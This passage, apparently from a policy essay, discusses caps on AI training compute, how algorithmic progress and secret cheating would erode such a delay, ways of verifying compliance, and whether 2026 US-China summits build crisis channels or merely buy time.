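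A ceiling on computing power alone would delay AI less each year, because better algorithms need less computing power to get the same result. If that need fell threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a company whose computing power had been cut by a factor of 100 could do as much as before the cut after a little over four years. If AI systems sped up the research so much that the need fell tenfold a year, it would take two years. Rendall and colleagues think this feedback loop may already have begun, because AI agents now do so much of the programming for AI development.

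The end of the delay could also be dangerous. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ operations for five years and governments then raise it to 10²⁷ in one step. Companies could use 1,000 times as much computing power with algorithms 243 times as efficient, an effective increase of almost 250,000-fold. Safety researchers would have spent those five years studying very different systems. Raising the ceiling gradually, as Finke proposes, would avoid most of this jump.

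Secret research would undo the benefit more quickly than any of these. Finke uses an estimate that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. If so, the trailing country could take the lead by cheating for a year while its rival complied. The delay would then have made the honest country less safe, and its leaders would look foolish as well as beaten. Governments' best use of a short delay may therefore be to develop ways of verifying compliance with a longer one. Engineers need years to produce tamper-proof chips, but they can start before anyone agrees on a limit.

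During a delay, it would be useful to know whether anyone was using the time well. Finke discusses asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years if unrestricted development resumed. Governments might not accept the estimate, because they could weigh mass unemployment or rogue AI differently from the council. Finke's alternative is to give the experts a list of specific unsolved problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. One might be to prove mathematically that an AI system meets its safety requirements. If nobody had solved any of them after three years, governments would at least know that the delay had achieved very little.

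### Are the 2026 summits only buying time?

Some analysts think Beijing is already using talks to postpone a confrontation on its own terms. In Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says Xi wanted to keep dragging things out and keep talking, and has succeeded. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks China has made gains on the issues of Taiwan and access to technology, while the United States has gained nothing strategically.

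Trade provides some support for this view. China is on schedule to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but it has delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and its exports of rare-earth minerals are far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, says Beijing has learned to keep its promises step by step, so that it has something to hold back if Washington becomes tougher. This works tolerably well for farm goods, where half a shipment still has half the value, but partial compliance with a limit on AI training could be worthless, because one hidden training run might be all a government needed.

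Research on mediation gives another reason for suspicion. Beardsley (2009), in *Intervention without leverage*, found that weak mediators were more common in conflicts within states when one side had a strong reason to stall, typically because fighting had become expensive, a leader who didn't answer to voters was under pressure at home, or bargaining power was shifting. Bargaining power in AI also shifts with every new model and chip factory, although the AI talks have no mediator.

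Still, talks only work as a stalling tactic if the other side holds back while they last, and Washington has held back very little on AI. Its rule on renting chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. American companies kept training larger models. Trump had said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. If the talks are a way of avoiding limits, both governments are using them that way, and it isn't clear which gains more from the time, since Beijing can build up its chip industry while American companies extend their lead.

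The case for the summits is that they build ways to communicate in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after waiting hours for each other's messages during the Cuban missile crisis. In August 2022, China cut off several military channels with the United States to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Biden and Xi agreed to reopen them at their summit in November 2023.

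The same period shows that a channel is of little use when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused his American counterpart's call because answering would have looked like accepting a reprimand. Regular summits may make such a call easier to take, because a leader who has just publicly embraced the American president has less to prove by ignoring him.

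According to Even Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China, just keeping things steady was a significant achievement in November, given the political turmoil in Washington. That stability may not last, as analysts expect the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test it, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

The channel for AI incidents is the best evidence that the summits have achieved anything beyond delay, but so far the governments have only announced it. They could easily test it by having officials on each side report an invented accident to the other. This would require no concessions and would at least show whether anyone answers.
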